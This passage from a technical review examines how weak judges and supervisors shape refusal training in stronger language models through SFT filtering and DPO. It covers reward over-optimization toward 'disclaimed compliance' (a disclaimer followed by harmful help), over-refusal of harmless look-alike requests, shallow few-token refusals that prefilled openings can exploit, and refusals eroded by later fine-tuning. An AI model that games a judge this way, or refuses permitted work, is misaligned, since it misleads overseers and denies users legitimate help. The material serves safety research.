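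The successful training also changed what the models wrote. Explicit refusals made up at most 1% of the final models' responses to harmful requests. More often, the models changed the subject, wrote what looked like instructions but contained nothing usable, or produced broken text. One model answered a request for a bomb-making tutorial with a recipe for a "bomb dish" of chicken fajitas. Testing a judge only on plain refusals and full instructions would give little evidence of how it handles these answers.

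Updated probes are therefore a partial remedy. They require access to the student's activations, and the experiment did not test whether they can stop a student from learning to write convincing fakes. In a separate experiment on honesty, updated probes made a model less likely to contradict its stated beliefs under pressure.

### What a validation score can support

A validation score estimates how often a judge errs on answers like those in the test, under the labelers' definition of harm. That is enough to reject a very poor judge. *RewardBench 2* (2025) compared reward models' benchmark scores with the results of training on their rewards. Low scores roughly predicted poor results, but reward models scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 led to similar training results. When the reward model and the model in training had different starting points, as a weak supervisor and a strong student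 normally do, even top-scoring reward models often failed to help.

A judge that does well on a simple labeling task may not be reliable when it has to give finer scores. In *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026), judges that seemed stable when choosing between two safety labels were much less reliable when scoring another task on several levels. Changes in formatting also reduced their reliability more than changes in meaning did. Both findings matter here because safe-completion training relies on graded safety scores, and a student's formatting can change as it learns.

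The developer's rules may change as well. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini et al., 2026) tested 13 judges and found that they seldom changed a verdict when the context or the definition of safety conflicted with their assumptions. A judge that did well when the policy was to refuse may therefore keep rejecting partial answers after the developer decides to allow them.

Some judges stay reliable throughout training. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), a small Qwen model wrote 25,600 answers over 100 training steps, and the researchers compared the judge's rewards with an answer key. The average reward stayed 4 to 6 percentage points below the model's true accuracy. Refusals have no answer key, so a developer would need people to label new answers from the current student, including those the judge passed. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward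 Models* (2025) recommends watching for shifts in the judge's scores and testing the trained model with something other than the reward model used in training.

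## What does a student learn by imitating weakly supervised refusals?

A judge's errors matter most once a student has learned from them. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), a weak supervisor can either write the student's target answers or choose them from answers that the strong model wrote. These two designs pass different errors on to the student.

### Writing the answers or choosing them

Lyu and colleagues used the first design, having small models write answers for a much larger student to imitate. If nobody checks these answers, the student learns from all of the small models' mistakes, such as refusing a harmless question or giving away a detail they failed to identify as dangerous. But a weak model can't reveal information it hasn't learned. If it hasn't learned how to start a car without the key, even its worst answer about car theft won't explain how. These gaps probably also make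 its safe partial answers less useful than the student's own would be.

In the second design, the strong model writes several candidate answers, a weak judge keeps those it rates acceptable, and the student trains on them. (The SFT stage of safe-completion training also filters answers with a judge.) The knowledge now comes from the strong model, so an unsafe answer that the judge wrongly accepts could contain better instructions than the judge could have written.

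Suppose that 20 of 100 candidates are disclaimed compliance and the other 80 are acceptable. A judge that missed about two thirds of the compliant answers, as Qwen3-8B did in Bin Safi's tests, would keep about 13 of the 20. If it also kept 72 of the 80 acceptable answers, 13 of the remaining 85 would be disclaimed compliance, so filtering would reduce the share of disclaimed compliance only from 20% to about 15%.

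A judge that is too strict may reject every safe partial answer, so the student never sees an example of helping in part. It may also reject every candidate answer to a request, which removes that request from the training data. Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, measured this second loss while preparing data for preference optimization. They sampled 50 answers to each of 10,813 prompts and skipped a prompt if a safety-scoring model rated none of its answers safe enough. This removed 34% of the prompts for one model and about 11.5% for two others. The removed prompts may be the ones on which a student most needs teaching. Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, describe a similar problem in mathematics, where simply filtering out wrong answers can leave a worse set of questions and a student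 that does badly on hard ones.

### What the loss counts

In both designs, the student minimizes the cross-entropy loss, which for one target answer is

L = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Here *x* is the request, *yₜ* is the token at position *t* in the target, and *p* is the probability the student assigns to that token after reading the request and the earlier part of the target. A token with a probability of 0.9 adds 0.11 to the loss, and one with a probability of 0.01 adds 4.61. The formula has no term for safety, so when a target contains both a disclaimer and the requested instructions, the student lowers its loss by learning to produce both.

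A badly written refusal is a different kind of noise from a wrong class label. Suppose that a weak supervisor labels 100 very similar harmful requests and wrongly marks 10 as acceptable. A student that can't tell those 10 from the rest learns to give "harmful" a probability of 0.9. When it has to pick one label, it picks "harmful" every time, so it doesn't repeat the supervisor's errors.

Suppose the supervisor writes 90 refusals and 10 sets of instructions. The student minimizes its loss by giving instructions a probability of about 0.1, so if it samples from these probabilities, it will comply about one time in ten. Always choosing the most likely token would prevent many of these errors, but it would not remove habits that all the answers share. If all 100 answers begin with the same apology or reveal the same dangerous detail, the data contain no majority of better answers to imitate.

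### The first few words

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2025) quotes the start of a 325-token refusal from Llama-2-7B-Chat. Each token adds a term to the loss, but the first few largely determine whether the model refuses. Most of the others concern wording and style.

Qi and colleagues measured the effect of the opening by giving 330 harmful requests to two pretrained models that had no safety training. They supplied the first words of each answer and let the model continue. The table gives the percentage of answers that GPT-4 judged harmful.

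| Opening supplied | Llama-2-7B | Gemma-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6 | 85.4 |
| "I apologize" | 14.4 | 14.1 |
| "I cannot" | 16.4 | 8.7 |
| "I am unable" | 8.1 | 3.9 |
| "I cannot fulfill" | 5.4 | 2.7 |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1 | 1.0 |

The models had evidently learned from ordinary text that an explicit refusal is rarely followed by compliance. A bare apology was less reliable, since about 14% of the answers that began with one apologized and then complied harmfully. The true share could be higher, because Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant found that judges from the GPT-4 family favored apologetic answers.

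Safety training seems to rely on this shortcut. Qi and colleagues compared safety-trained models with their pretrained versions on the same harmful answers. The probabilities that the two versions gave to the next token differed most over the first few tokens and much less after that. In the extreme case, a model could rule out a harmful answer just by never writing its first token:

p(whole answer) = p(first token) × p(rest, given the first token) = 0 × 1 = 0

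Such a model would still be certain to finish the answer if it began one. Ordinary SFT does little to prevent this, because people don't naturally write answers that start to give harmful instructions and then break off to refuse. Qi and colleagues built 256 such examples and trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on them, along with ordinary instructions. The model became much better at refusing after it had started a harmful answer. A weak supervisor that writes or selects normal-looking answers would not supply these examples.

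*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues) offers an explanation for the pattern. Early tokens influence everything that follows and produce a stronger training signal, while later parts of an answer keep many of the pretrained model's preferences for formatting and punctuation. Counting the terms in the loss therefore understates how strongly a student learns the openings of its supervisor's answers.

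A strong student might learn to open an answer as the weak writer does and then continue from its own knowledge. It could then explain a real refusal better than the writer does, but it could also give better instructions where the writer apologizes and then gives them anyway.

### An apology that spreads to harmless questions

Students can also learn to refuse too much. In *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained three models on 20,000 ordinary examples and 1,000 harmful requests with refusals written by GPT-4o. The two larger models learned to reject more than 90% of harmful requests, but also rejected more than 20% of harmless requests that looked dangerous. The smallest model's probability of refusing to describe how a hurricane forms reached about 10% during training.

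Lu and colleagues explain this with an approximate rule. When a student learns to refuse a request *x*, the change in its probability of refusing another request *x′* depends on how similar the two are to the model:

ΔP(refuse | x′) ∝ K(x′, x)

*K* measures how much a training step on one request changes the model's output on another. Lu and colleagues found that *K* was high between harmful requests and their harmless look-alikes, and that ordinary SFT barely changed it.

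Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, tested which part of the target answer makes the problem worse. They divided refusals into a statement, such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request", and a rationale that explains what is wrong with the request. Of the 2,163 answers in their source dataset, 1,922 had both. Kim and Kim used Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct to rewrite 256 answers in several versions:

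- Some versions kept only the statement or only the rationale.
- Others kept both but moved the statement to the middle or the end.
- Two versions differed in whether the rationale named the requested act or called it something like "this kind of behavior".

They then trained four pretrained models on each version, mixed with 1,024 ordinary examples. The next table shows the percentage of requests the students complied with. The harmless requests all look dangerous, and the two figures for harmful requests come from the AdvBench and MaliciousInstruct test sets.

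| Student | Harmless, statement only | Harmless, both | Harmless, rationale only | Harmful, both | Harmful, rationale only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46 | 40 | 65 | 2 and 2 | 2 and 6 |
| Mistral-7B | 55 | 52 | 76 | 1 and 0 | 4 and 6 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 54 | 48 | 68 | 1 and 3 | 0 and 3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 42 | 47 | 71 | 2 and 2 | 3 and 3 |

Removing the statement raised compliance with harmless requests by 20 to 25 points. It also slightly raised compliance with harmful requests in some cases, most clearly for Mistral. That increase may not be real, because with GPT-5.1 as the judge, the two kinds of training differed by at most three points and neither was consistently safer. On four harder safety benchmarks, their average rates of harmful compliance were also within a point of each other.

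Moving the refusal statement to the end of the answer gave part of the benefit, raising Llama's compliance with harmless requests from 40% to 56%. Rationales that named the requested act worked better than generic ones, at 75% against 63%. But with specific rationales, Mistral complied with 8% of the harmful requests in MaliciousInstruct, compared with 3% with generic ones. A single sentence of rationale, about as long as a refusal statement, worked roughly as well as the full version, so the length of the answers doesn't explain the results.

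Repeated wording seems to cause much of the refusal of harmless requests, even when the words have nothing to do with safety. When every rationale began with "Thank you for asking!", Llama answered only 45% of harmless requests, down from 65%. Replacing the original refusal statements with 15 differently worded ones raised the share Llama answered from 40% to 55%, but with the same change Mistral complied with about 10% of harmful requests.

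Kim and Kim also added the statement only to answers to requests that contained a particular word. When the word was "steal", Llama's compliance with harmless questions containing it fell from 64% to 52%, and Qwen's fell from 42% to 16%. Such a student might refuse a car owner who asks how to stop someone from stealing the car. But the side effects were wider than Kim and Kim suggest. Llama's compliance with harmless questions about money fell from 60% to 42% even when the chosen word was "steal", "drug", "kill" or "shoot".

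These figures depend on the judge, which was again Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. With the prompt that Kim and Kim wrote for harmful requests, the judge was right on 98% of 120 test answers. On answers to harmless requests, the same prompt reached a kappa of only 0.48 against human labels, because the judge counted answers as compliant even if they refused and then offered generic suggestions. A stricter prompt reached 0.81, and the WildGuard classifier reached 0.60. Kim and Kim used the stricter prompt for harmless requests, so their main result depends on the better-tested judge. The human labels are also limited, because five graduate students labeled only 550 answers, all from a Llama student trained on rationales, and only one person read each answer.

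Searching for refusal phrases would have been a poor way to detect refusals here, since students trained only on rationales are unlikely to use such phrases. *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains* (2026) avoids phrase matching because that method undercounts refusals in fine-tuned models, by an amount that depends on the models' style.

### How long the behavior lasts

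Kim and Kim tested their students immediately after safety training, but further training can weaken refusals even when the new data are harmless. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, training on Alpaca, a set of general instructions, weakened refusal in all 21 cases across seven chat models. Compliance with harmful requests rose by a median of 22 points. Training on grade-school math problems usually changed compliance by only a few points.

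Zhang and colleagues asked whether the wording of refusals affects how well they persist. They suspected that a stock refusal is a habit only loosely connected to the request and easy to overwrite. In one experiment, a student learned to respond to harmful requests with a fixed refusal about as quickly as with a fixed sentence on an unrelated subject, within roughly 100 training steps. To produce either response, it only had to recognize that a request was harmful.

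In the main experiment, Zhang and colleagues compared three kinds of target answer: stock refusals from a list, the usual answers of an instruction-tuned model from the student's own family, and the answers that model gave when asked to analyze why the request was harmful and respond accordingly. The Llama and Qwen models that wrote these answers had such a strong tendency to refuse that the researchers first had to weaken it. This step reduced the share of the Llama model's answers that opened with a conventional refusal from 94% to 0.2%.

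Each student trained on 1,000 harmful and 9,000 ordinary requests, then on another 10,000 ordinary examples from Alpaca. A model judge scored the students' answers to harmful requests. The table shows the percentage of these answers rated harmful before and after the Alpaca training.

| Student | Stock refusals | Writer's usual answers | Explanatory answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.3 → 74.8 | 46.5 → 63.8 | 28.8 → 58.7 |
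| Mistral-7B | 23.9 → 86.5 | 18.3 → 73.2 | 10.5 → 70.1 |
| Llama-3-8B | 41.9 → 79.8 | 37.7 → 68.7 | 35.1 → 60.6 |

Training on explanatory answers led to the lowest harmful rates at both stages, but the rate did not always rise less between them. Qwen's harmful rate rose by 30 points when it had been trained on explanatory answers and by 26 when it had been trained on stock refusals, so the explanatory version finished lower only because it started lower. In all nine cases, more than half of the answers were harmful by the end.

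Zhang and colleagues found stronger evidence that refusals learned from explanatory answers survive better when they then trained the Llama students on math problems. The share of harmful requests refused fell from 61% to 16% in students taught with stock refusals and from 68% to 34% in those taught with explanatory answers. Training on math problems usually caused much smaller losses in finished chat models. Refusals learned from only 1,000 examples may be especially fragile, though the models and training setups also differed.

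Explanatory targets did not remove dangerous detail from the students' answers. A grader found at least moderately specific harmful content in 20.8% of the Llama student's answers after explanatory targets and 23.5% after stock refusals. At a higher threshold, the order reversed, with 5.2% after explanatory targets and 4.0% after stock refusals. The second difference is only about six answers out of 520, but it is a reason not to treat a thoughtful explanation as proof that the answer is safe.

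False refusals did not improve either, which seems to conflict with Kim and Kim's results. Llama refused 9.6% of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones after training on explanatory refusals, and 9.2% after training on stock refusals. This left less room for improvement than in Kim and Kim's study, where students trained on bare statements failed to answer 44% to 69% of the same requests. Safety examples made up 20% of Kim and Kim's training data, twice the share that Zhang and colleagues used, and their stricter judge also counted evasive answers as refusals.

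### When the writer is weaker than the student

None of these experiments trained the student on text from a weaker model. Lu and colleagues used refusals from GPT-4o, Kim and Kim used a 70-billion-parameter model to rewrite answers for much smaller students, and Zhang and colleagues used a more fully trained relative of the student. Their results show how the form of a refusal affects the student that copies it, but not what happens when the refusals misidentify the danger.

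Kim and Kim trained two larger students, with 70 and 72 billion parameters, about the same size as the writer. The larger Llama student answered 40% of harmless requests after training on statements and 71% after training on rationales, much like the eight-billion-parameter version. The larger student therefore still showed the side effects of a stock phrase. A student much stronger than its writer would probably copy such phrases too.

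Two papers on other tasks used training examples written by models that were actually weaker than the student. In *A transfer learning framework for weak-to-strong generalization* (2024), strong models learned to answer in a particular persona from weak models' examples, but their accuracy fell well below what it was before training. On another task, the damage grew as the weak answers got worse. If refusals work the same way, a student could lose some of its understanding of what makes a request dangerous while it learns how to decline.

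Having the strong model rewrite the weak answers before training on them largely prevented the loss of accuracy. When rewriting refusals, the strong model could use its own knowledge to correct a poor explanation, but it could also add a dangerous detail that the weak writer never knew, so someone would still have to check the rewritten refusals. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) proves, for a simplified model of the problem, that training on weak answers does not lead to the correct behavior even with unlimited data, and that refining the answers first does not fully solve this.

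A strong student has a better chance of improving on its supervisor when the two know different things. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) examines whether complementary knowledge explains how a student with 60% accuracy could reach 75% by learning from a supervisor with 70% accuracy. Suppose a weak writer refuses to explain how to make several dangerous compounds but would not recognize a less familiar one. A student that knows the compounds are similar might extend the refusal to all of them. The same spreading effect causes false refusals, but here it corrects the writer. It would work best if the training data left out the unfamiliar compound. If the writer had supplied full instructions for it, the loss would reward the student for copying them, and Shi and colleagues found that strong models can fit their supervisors' errors closely.

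What a model learns from refusal training can also fail to generalize. In *PsychoSafe* (2026), a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model learned to pair refusals with emotional support and referrals to outside help, and did so almost perfectly in the five areas its training covered. But it gave safe answers to adversarial prompts from other areas much less often than before the training.

Researchers would have to compare a student's mistakes with its weak supervisor's on the same requests to find out whether the student corrects the supervisor's refusals or copies them. Lyu and colleagues had suitable models for this, but they reported overall harmlessness scores and preferences, which don't show which of the supervisors' mistakes the student kept.

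## What does a student learn when a weak judge ranks its responses?

A student that imitates filtered answers learns from the answers the judge accepts, roughly in proportion to how often each kind occurs. Preference optimization can change these proportions, so a kind of answer that was rare before training can become the usual one if the judge rates it highly.

### How DPO uses a ranking

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced DPO. Suppose that the judge reads a request *x* and prefers answer A to answer B. DPO compares the student with a reference model, usually a frozen copy of the student from before this stage:

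m = β log[π(A|x) / π₀(A|x)] − β log[π(B|x) / π₀(B|x)]

L = −log σ(m)

Here π(A|x) is the probability that the student gives to the whole of answer A, and π₀(A|x) is the probability that the reference model gives it. The function σ(m) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵐ) turns the margin *m* into a number between 0 and 1, which can be read as the student's implied probability that A is the better answer. At the start the student and the reference model are identical, so *m* is 0 and the loss is 0.69. The loss falls as the student makes A more probable relative to B. A smaller β lets the student move further from the reference model.

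When the judge ranks response A above response B, the loss depends only on how likely the student is to write A relative to B. If the student becomes half as likely to write A and a tenth as likely to write B, that ratio rises fivefold and the loss falls. But the student now writes both responses less often, so it must be writing something else more often.

*Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) found that training a model to prefer one refusal over another can make it refuse less often. The study used DPO to train two chat models to refuse unsafe prompts. For more than 70% of the prompts, both the preferred and the rejected answer were refusals. Training made even the preferred refusals less likely, and some of the lost probability went to compliant answers. On the training prompts, the refusal rate of Gemma-2B-IT fell from 80.5% to 54.8%, and that of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 74.4% to 33.4%.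 A judge could therefore rank every pair of refusals correctly and still help produce a student that complies with unsafe prompts.

### Random flips and consistent mistakes

Weak judges also get rankings wrong. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, studied the simplest case, in which chance reverses each ranking with the same probability ε, below one half. If a judge without this noise would prefer A with probability *p*, the noisy judge prefers it with probability

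p′ = (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p)

which means that

p′ − ½ = (1 − 2ε)(p − ½)

Suppose the noise-free judge prefers a safe partial answer to disclaimed compliance 90% of the time. With a flip rate ε of 0.1, that falls to 82%. The safe answer is still preferred in most comparisons, and more data can make up for the weaker signal. Chowdhury and colleagues prove, for a simplified kind of model, that the error of their corrected method grows at most in proportion to 1/(1 − 2ε) and shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons. By that bound, offsetting a flip rate of 0.1 takes about 1.6 times as many comparisons, and a rate of 0.4 takes 25 times as many.

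A common version of the loss assumes that a fraction ε of the labels is wrong:

L = −(1 − ε) log σ(m) − ε log σ(−m)

This is conservative DPO. It averages the loss for the ranking as given and the loss for the reversed ranking, which keeps the student from becoming too certain of any one label. Chowdhury and colleagues point out that it still gives a biased estimate of the loss on correct labels. Their robust version subtracts the reversed term instead and rescales the result:

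L = [−(1 − ε) log σ(m) + ε log σ(−m)] / (1 − 2ε)

This loss, averaged over random flips in the rankings, equals the ordinary DPO loss on the correct rankings. In experiments with movie-review sentiment and Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, it was more robust to added flips than ordinary or conservative DPO.

Now suppose that the judge always prefers disclaimed compliance to a safe partial answer and ranks everything else correctly. More data won't help, because every new comparison of these two kinds of answer repeats the mistake. Nor will a correction that assumes the same ε for every pair. One can see why from how hard each loss pushes the student toward the answer labeled as better (leaving out the common factor β):

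| Loss | Strength of the push |
|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 1 − σ(m) |
| Conservative DPO | 1 − σ(m) − ε |
| Robust DPO | 1 − σ(m) + ε/(1 − 2ε) |

Ordinary DPO's updates shrink as the student adopts the judge's ranking. If the judge prefers a wrong answer, conservative DPO with ε at 0.1 stops strengthening the student's implied preference for that answer once it reaches 90%, which limits the damage without reversing it. Robust DPO keeps strengthening the preference. This works when labels are flipped at random, because the flipped pairs offset some of the updates from the others. A judge that always makes the same mistake produces no opposing pairs, so robust DPO would reinforce the mistake more strongly than ordinary DPO.

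Tests with random label noise can therefore make preference learning from a weak judge look safer than it is. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), reward models trained with 25% of their labels randomly corrupted were 88.5% accurate on safety comparisons, and corrupting 50% lowered this only to 87.8%. A systematic shift in the labels also made little difference, but it was a general calibration error that did not favor one kind of answer. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues theoretically that if the state of human raters moves their preference from 50% to 53% on one class of prompts, a reward model may learn a small, steady advantage for one kind of response, which later training can enlarge. The argument is about people, but it applies equally to a judge model that is swayed by apologies.

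### The same mistake under two training methods

An invented example can show how much the training method matters. A base model answers the question about car thieves many times. Of its answers, 40% are hard refusals, 30% are safe partial answers, 10% are disclaimed compliance and 20% are full compliance. A weak judge gives hard refusals a score of 0.3, safe partial answers 0.6, disclaimed compliance 0.8 and full compliance 0. Its only error is on disclaimed compliance, which should score 0, so it scores 90% of the answers correctly.

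For SFT, a developer keeps the answers that score above 0.5. This leaves the 30% that are safe partial answers and the 10% that are disclaimed compliance, so a student that reproduces its training data will write disclaimed compliance 25% of the time.

Preference optimization usually aims for a high score while penalizing distance from the base model. As Chowdhury and colleagues set out, the policy that makes the best trade-off multiplies the base model's probability of each answer by an exponential:

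new share ∝ base share × exp(score / β)

When β is 0.2, the weight of disclaimed compliance is 0.1 × e⁴ ≈ 5.46. The four weights add up to 13.48, so its share is about 40%. The table gives the results for other values of β. Its last two columns show the average score of the student's answers, first according to the judge and then according to the true values.

| Training | Hard refusal | Safe partial | Disclaimed compliance | Full compliance | Judge's average | True average |
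|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 40% | 30% | 10% | 20% | 0.38 | 0.30 |
| SFT on scores above 0.5 | 0% | 75% | 25% | 0% | 0.65 | 0.45 |
| Reweighting, β = 0.4 | 27.1% | 43.0% | 23.6% | 6.4% | 0.53 | 0.34 |
| Reweighting, β = 0.2 | 13.3% | 44.7% | 40.5% | 1.5% | 0.63 | 0.31 |
| Reweighting, β = 0.1 | 1.9% | 28.3% | 69.8% | 0.0% | 0.73 | 0.18 |
| Reweighting, β = 0.05 | 0.0% | 5.2% | 94.8% | 0.0% | 0.79 | 0.03 |
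| Reweighting with true scores, β = 0.2 | 22.1% | 74.2% | 1.2% | 2.5% | – | 0.51 |

The filter treats every answer above the cutoff alike, so the student still writes one case of disclaimed compliance for every three safe partial answers. Reweighting also favors answers scored 0.8 over those scored 0.6, so the share of disclaimed compliance approaches 100% as β approaches 0. With true scores and β at 0.2, that share would be about 1%, so the judge's one mistake accounts for nearly all of the 40% share.

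The judge's 90% accuracy is also misleading. Among randomly drawn pairs of the base model's answers that differ in true value, the judge ranks 21% wrongly, and all of these mistakes favor disclaimed compliance. A safe partial answer always loses to disclaimed compliance, whereas it would win 79% of their comparisons if the same 21% of mistakes fell at random.

The result assumes that each kind of answer has a single score, that the judge does not change, and that the students learn their target distributions exactly. The reweighting formula describes DPO only if the judge chooses probabilistically, preferring disclaimed compliance to a safe partial answer only about 55% of the time, since σ(0.8 − 0.6) ≈ 0.55. If the judge always chose the answer with the higher score, the DPO loss would keep falling as the student shifted more probability to that answer, and only stopping training early would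 keep the student from shifting all of it.

SFT does better in this example partly because of the numbers chosen. With a cutoff of 0.7, only disclaimed compliance would pass the filter, and SFT would produce it 100% of the time. With β above about 0.37, reweighting would produce less of it than the 25% that SFT produces at the original cutoff. The example still shows that a fixed filter limits how far one mistake can spread among the answers it keeps, while stronger preference optimization spreads the mistake further.

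It also reproduces a familiar sign of over-optimization. As β falls, the judge's average score rises steadily, while the true average rises slightly and then drops to almost zero. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) found this pattern in real training. When the judge did not reason before scoring, students' rewards from it kept rising, but their scores from a stronger judge, used as the standard, began to fall. Students trained with reasoning judges scored very high with the stronger judge too. This is encouraging for weak supervisors that can reason, although the standard was itself a model and the tasks were not specifically about refusal. *Direct Preference Optimization* had left open how over-optimization would appear in DPO.

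### What happened when models replaced human labelers

Developers have used models as safety judges for years. *Constitutional AI* (2022) described how to train a harmless assistant using a short list of written principles instead of human labels for harm. One aim was for the assistant to explain its objections to harmful requests instead of evading them. The paper also presented AI feedback as a way to scale supervision as models reach or exceed human ability, an early version of the concern behind weak-to-strong experiments.

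*Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024) used a language model to grade whether answers followed explicit rules, then used the grades in reinforcement learning. Unusually, it varied the size of the grader while keeping the student the same. Safety stayed about constant across grader sizes. With small graders, training seemed mainly to encourage refusal, and the student learned to refuse well. The quality of its hard refusals was lower with medium-sized graders and rose again with large ones. A weak grader can thus produce a student that looks safe because it has learned the easiest part of the policy. The small judges in Bin Safi's tests made the opposite error and passed harmful answers, so a judge's weakness alone doesn't determine which way a student will go wrong.

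The most favorable evidence comes from *Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment*, whose weak labeler had only 125 million parameters. Tao and Li trained it on part of HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness, and had it label the rest. Students first learned to imitate the answers this labeler preferred, then trained on its rankings with DPO. For comparison, other students learned from the original human labels.

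The labeler agreed with people on only 60.6% of the pairs. Even so, a student with 1.3 billion parameters trained on its labels received an average score of 4.84 from a larger reward model, compared with 4.63 for a student trained on human labels. Across five other random splits of the data, the averages were 4.81 for weak labels and 4.67 for human labels, with variances of 0.12 and 0.14, so it is safer to conclude that the weak labels matched the human ones than that they were better. GPT-4 compared the two kinds of student on 100 prompts and preferred each about half the time. Larger labelers, including GPT-4, gave no clear advantage.

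Tao and Li also tested whether the labeler's mistakes behaved like random noise. They reversed a random 39.4% of the human labels to match the labeler's error rate, and trained students on different parts of each dataset. The untrained student scored about 2.2.

| Training pairs | Score with the weak labeler's labels | Score with randomly reversed human labels |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 4.84 | 3.91 |
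| Only pairs that agree with people | 4.78 | 4.57 |
| Only pairs that contradict people | 4.01 | 1.53 |

The weak labeler's errors did much less harm than random errors at the same rate, whereas in the invented example consistent mistakes are worse than random ones. The difference lies in which pairs the labeler got wrong. Tao and Li found that it mostly disagreed with people when two answers were close in quality, and in 44.3% of the disagreements the reward model gave the labeler's choice the higher score. A mistake about two nearly equal answers does little harm, however often the judge repeats it. Disclaimed compliance and a safe partial answer may look nearly equal to a weak judge, but disclaimed compliance helps the thief much more.

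We can also learn little about refusal from this evidence, because Tao and Li did not separately measure how often the students refused or complied with harmful requests. The grader, a reward model, may also share the weak labeler's preferences. In one example from the paper, about the health benefits of vegetables, the human annotator preferred an answer that asked what the user meant. The weak labeler preferred one that named some vegetables, and the reward model scored that answer more than twice as high. A direct answer is reasonable for a question about vegetables, but if the labeler and grader both favored direct answers to harmful requests, the student's scores would rise as it became less safe.

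Reward models seem to learn a preference for compliance easily. In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) trained small reward models on 25 overlapping subsets of human preference data and compared how well the models ranked a pair of answers when it was in the training data and when it was not. The models did substantially worse when people had preferred the refusal than when they had preferred the answer that complied. They had to memorize the pairs in which the refusal was preferred because they did not generalize to them. On new pairs, they tended to rely on simple cues such as length and compliance. The data came from general conversations, where compliance is usually right, so a developer who trains a weak safety judge on similar data may need to add many examples in which compliance is wrong.

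### Giving confident rankings more weight

If a weak labeler errs mainly on close comparisons, a developer could rely on it less when it is unsure. Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, multiply the DPO loss for each pair by

weight = 2 × [σ(score of A − score of B) − 0.5]

where the scores come from the weak labeler and A is the answer it prefers. The weight is 0 when the two scores are equal and approaches 1 when they are far apart. Afzali and colleagues trained the labelers on 30% of the human-labeled data and had them label the remaining 70% for the student.

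On the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF, the 125-million-parameter weak labeler agreed with human labels on 69.1% of pairs, and the 500-million-parameter one on 65.3%. Students trained on the weighted weak labels did better than students trained on human labels for the whole dataset. A reward model scored the 1.3-billion-parameter student's answer above its answer from before preference optimization 72.9% of the time with weighted weak labels and 69.2% with human labels. For the 7-billion-parameter student, the rates were 72.0% and 65.7%. Weighting also did slightly better than keeping only the most confident 30% of the labels. Each figure comes from a single run, and again nobody counted refusals or harmful answers.

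Weighting by confidence helps only if the judge is less confident when it is wrong. With the invented scores for the question about car thieves, the formula gives a weight of 0.10 to the mistaken preference for disclaimed compliance over a safe partial answer. But it gives 0.24 to the mistaken preference for disclaimed compliance over a hard refusal, and only 0.15 to the correct preference for a safe partial answer over a hard refusal. Weighting therefore reduces the influence of one of the judge's mistakes and increases that of another.

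### Which pairs the judge compares

A student's training also depends on who wrote the answers in each pair. In *More is Less*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this with six models of seven or eight billion parameters. They kept the same 10,000 safety-related prompts and varied the source of the preferred and rejected answers. After DPO, GPT-4o rated each student's answers to 100 harmful requests from 1 to 5. The table gives the share rated 5, the most harmful, averaged over the six students.

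| Preferred answer | Rejected answer | Most harmful rating |
|---|---|---|
| Human-preferred answer from the dataset | Student's own answer | 57% |
| Answer from a larger model | Student's own answer | 55% |
| GPT-4o's answer | Student's own answer | 54% |
| Best answer from six similar models | Worst answer from the same models | 28% |
| Human-preferred answer from the dataset | Human-rejected answer from the dataset | 26% |
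| Best answer from eleven models, including GPT-4o | Worst answer from the same models | 22% |
| Student's best answer | Student's worst answer | 14% |

All six students were much less safe after training on better-written examples from a stronger model than after training on their own answers. The source of the examples made almost no difference to their scores on general knowledge and reasoning.

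Wang and colleagues think the students learned to recognize the source of an answer instead of what made it safe. When GPT-4o wrote the preferred answers, a simple linear classifier could separate them from the rejected ones almost perfectly, and the DPO loss fell nearly to zero within the first few training steps. Pairs of the student's own answers were harder to separate, and the loss fell slowly. The safest students were trained on pairs of moderate difficulty. Pairs that were too hard to separate may have had no consistent difference in safety to learn from.

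The researchers did not identify which surface features were responsible. In one setup, the rate of most harmful answers was 51%. Matching the average lengths of preferred and rejected answers changed it to 49%, removing odd formatting raised it to 60%, and matching the answers' relevance to the prompt gave 53%.

The comparison also changes both where the answers came from and how they were ranked. When the preferred answer came from GPT-4o, a larger model or the dataset and the rejected one came from the student, no judge compared them. The researchers marked the outside answer as better even if the student's was safer. In the pooled data and the student's own pairs, a reward model chose the best and worst answers. The gap between 14% and 22% or 28% is therefore a fairer estimate of how much mixing sources hurts than the gap between 14% and 54%.

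When a weak supervisor writes the preferred answers for a stronger student, the two answers in each pair come from different sources. This doesn't always fail. Lyu and colleagues improved harmlessness by pairing weak supervisors' answers with those of a misbehaving copy of the student. Having the judge rank the student's own answers avoids mixing sources, but an apology is more likely to sway the judge when the answers are alike, as in Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant's tests.

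### Judge-made labels and refusal rates

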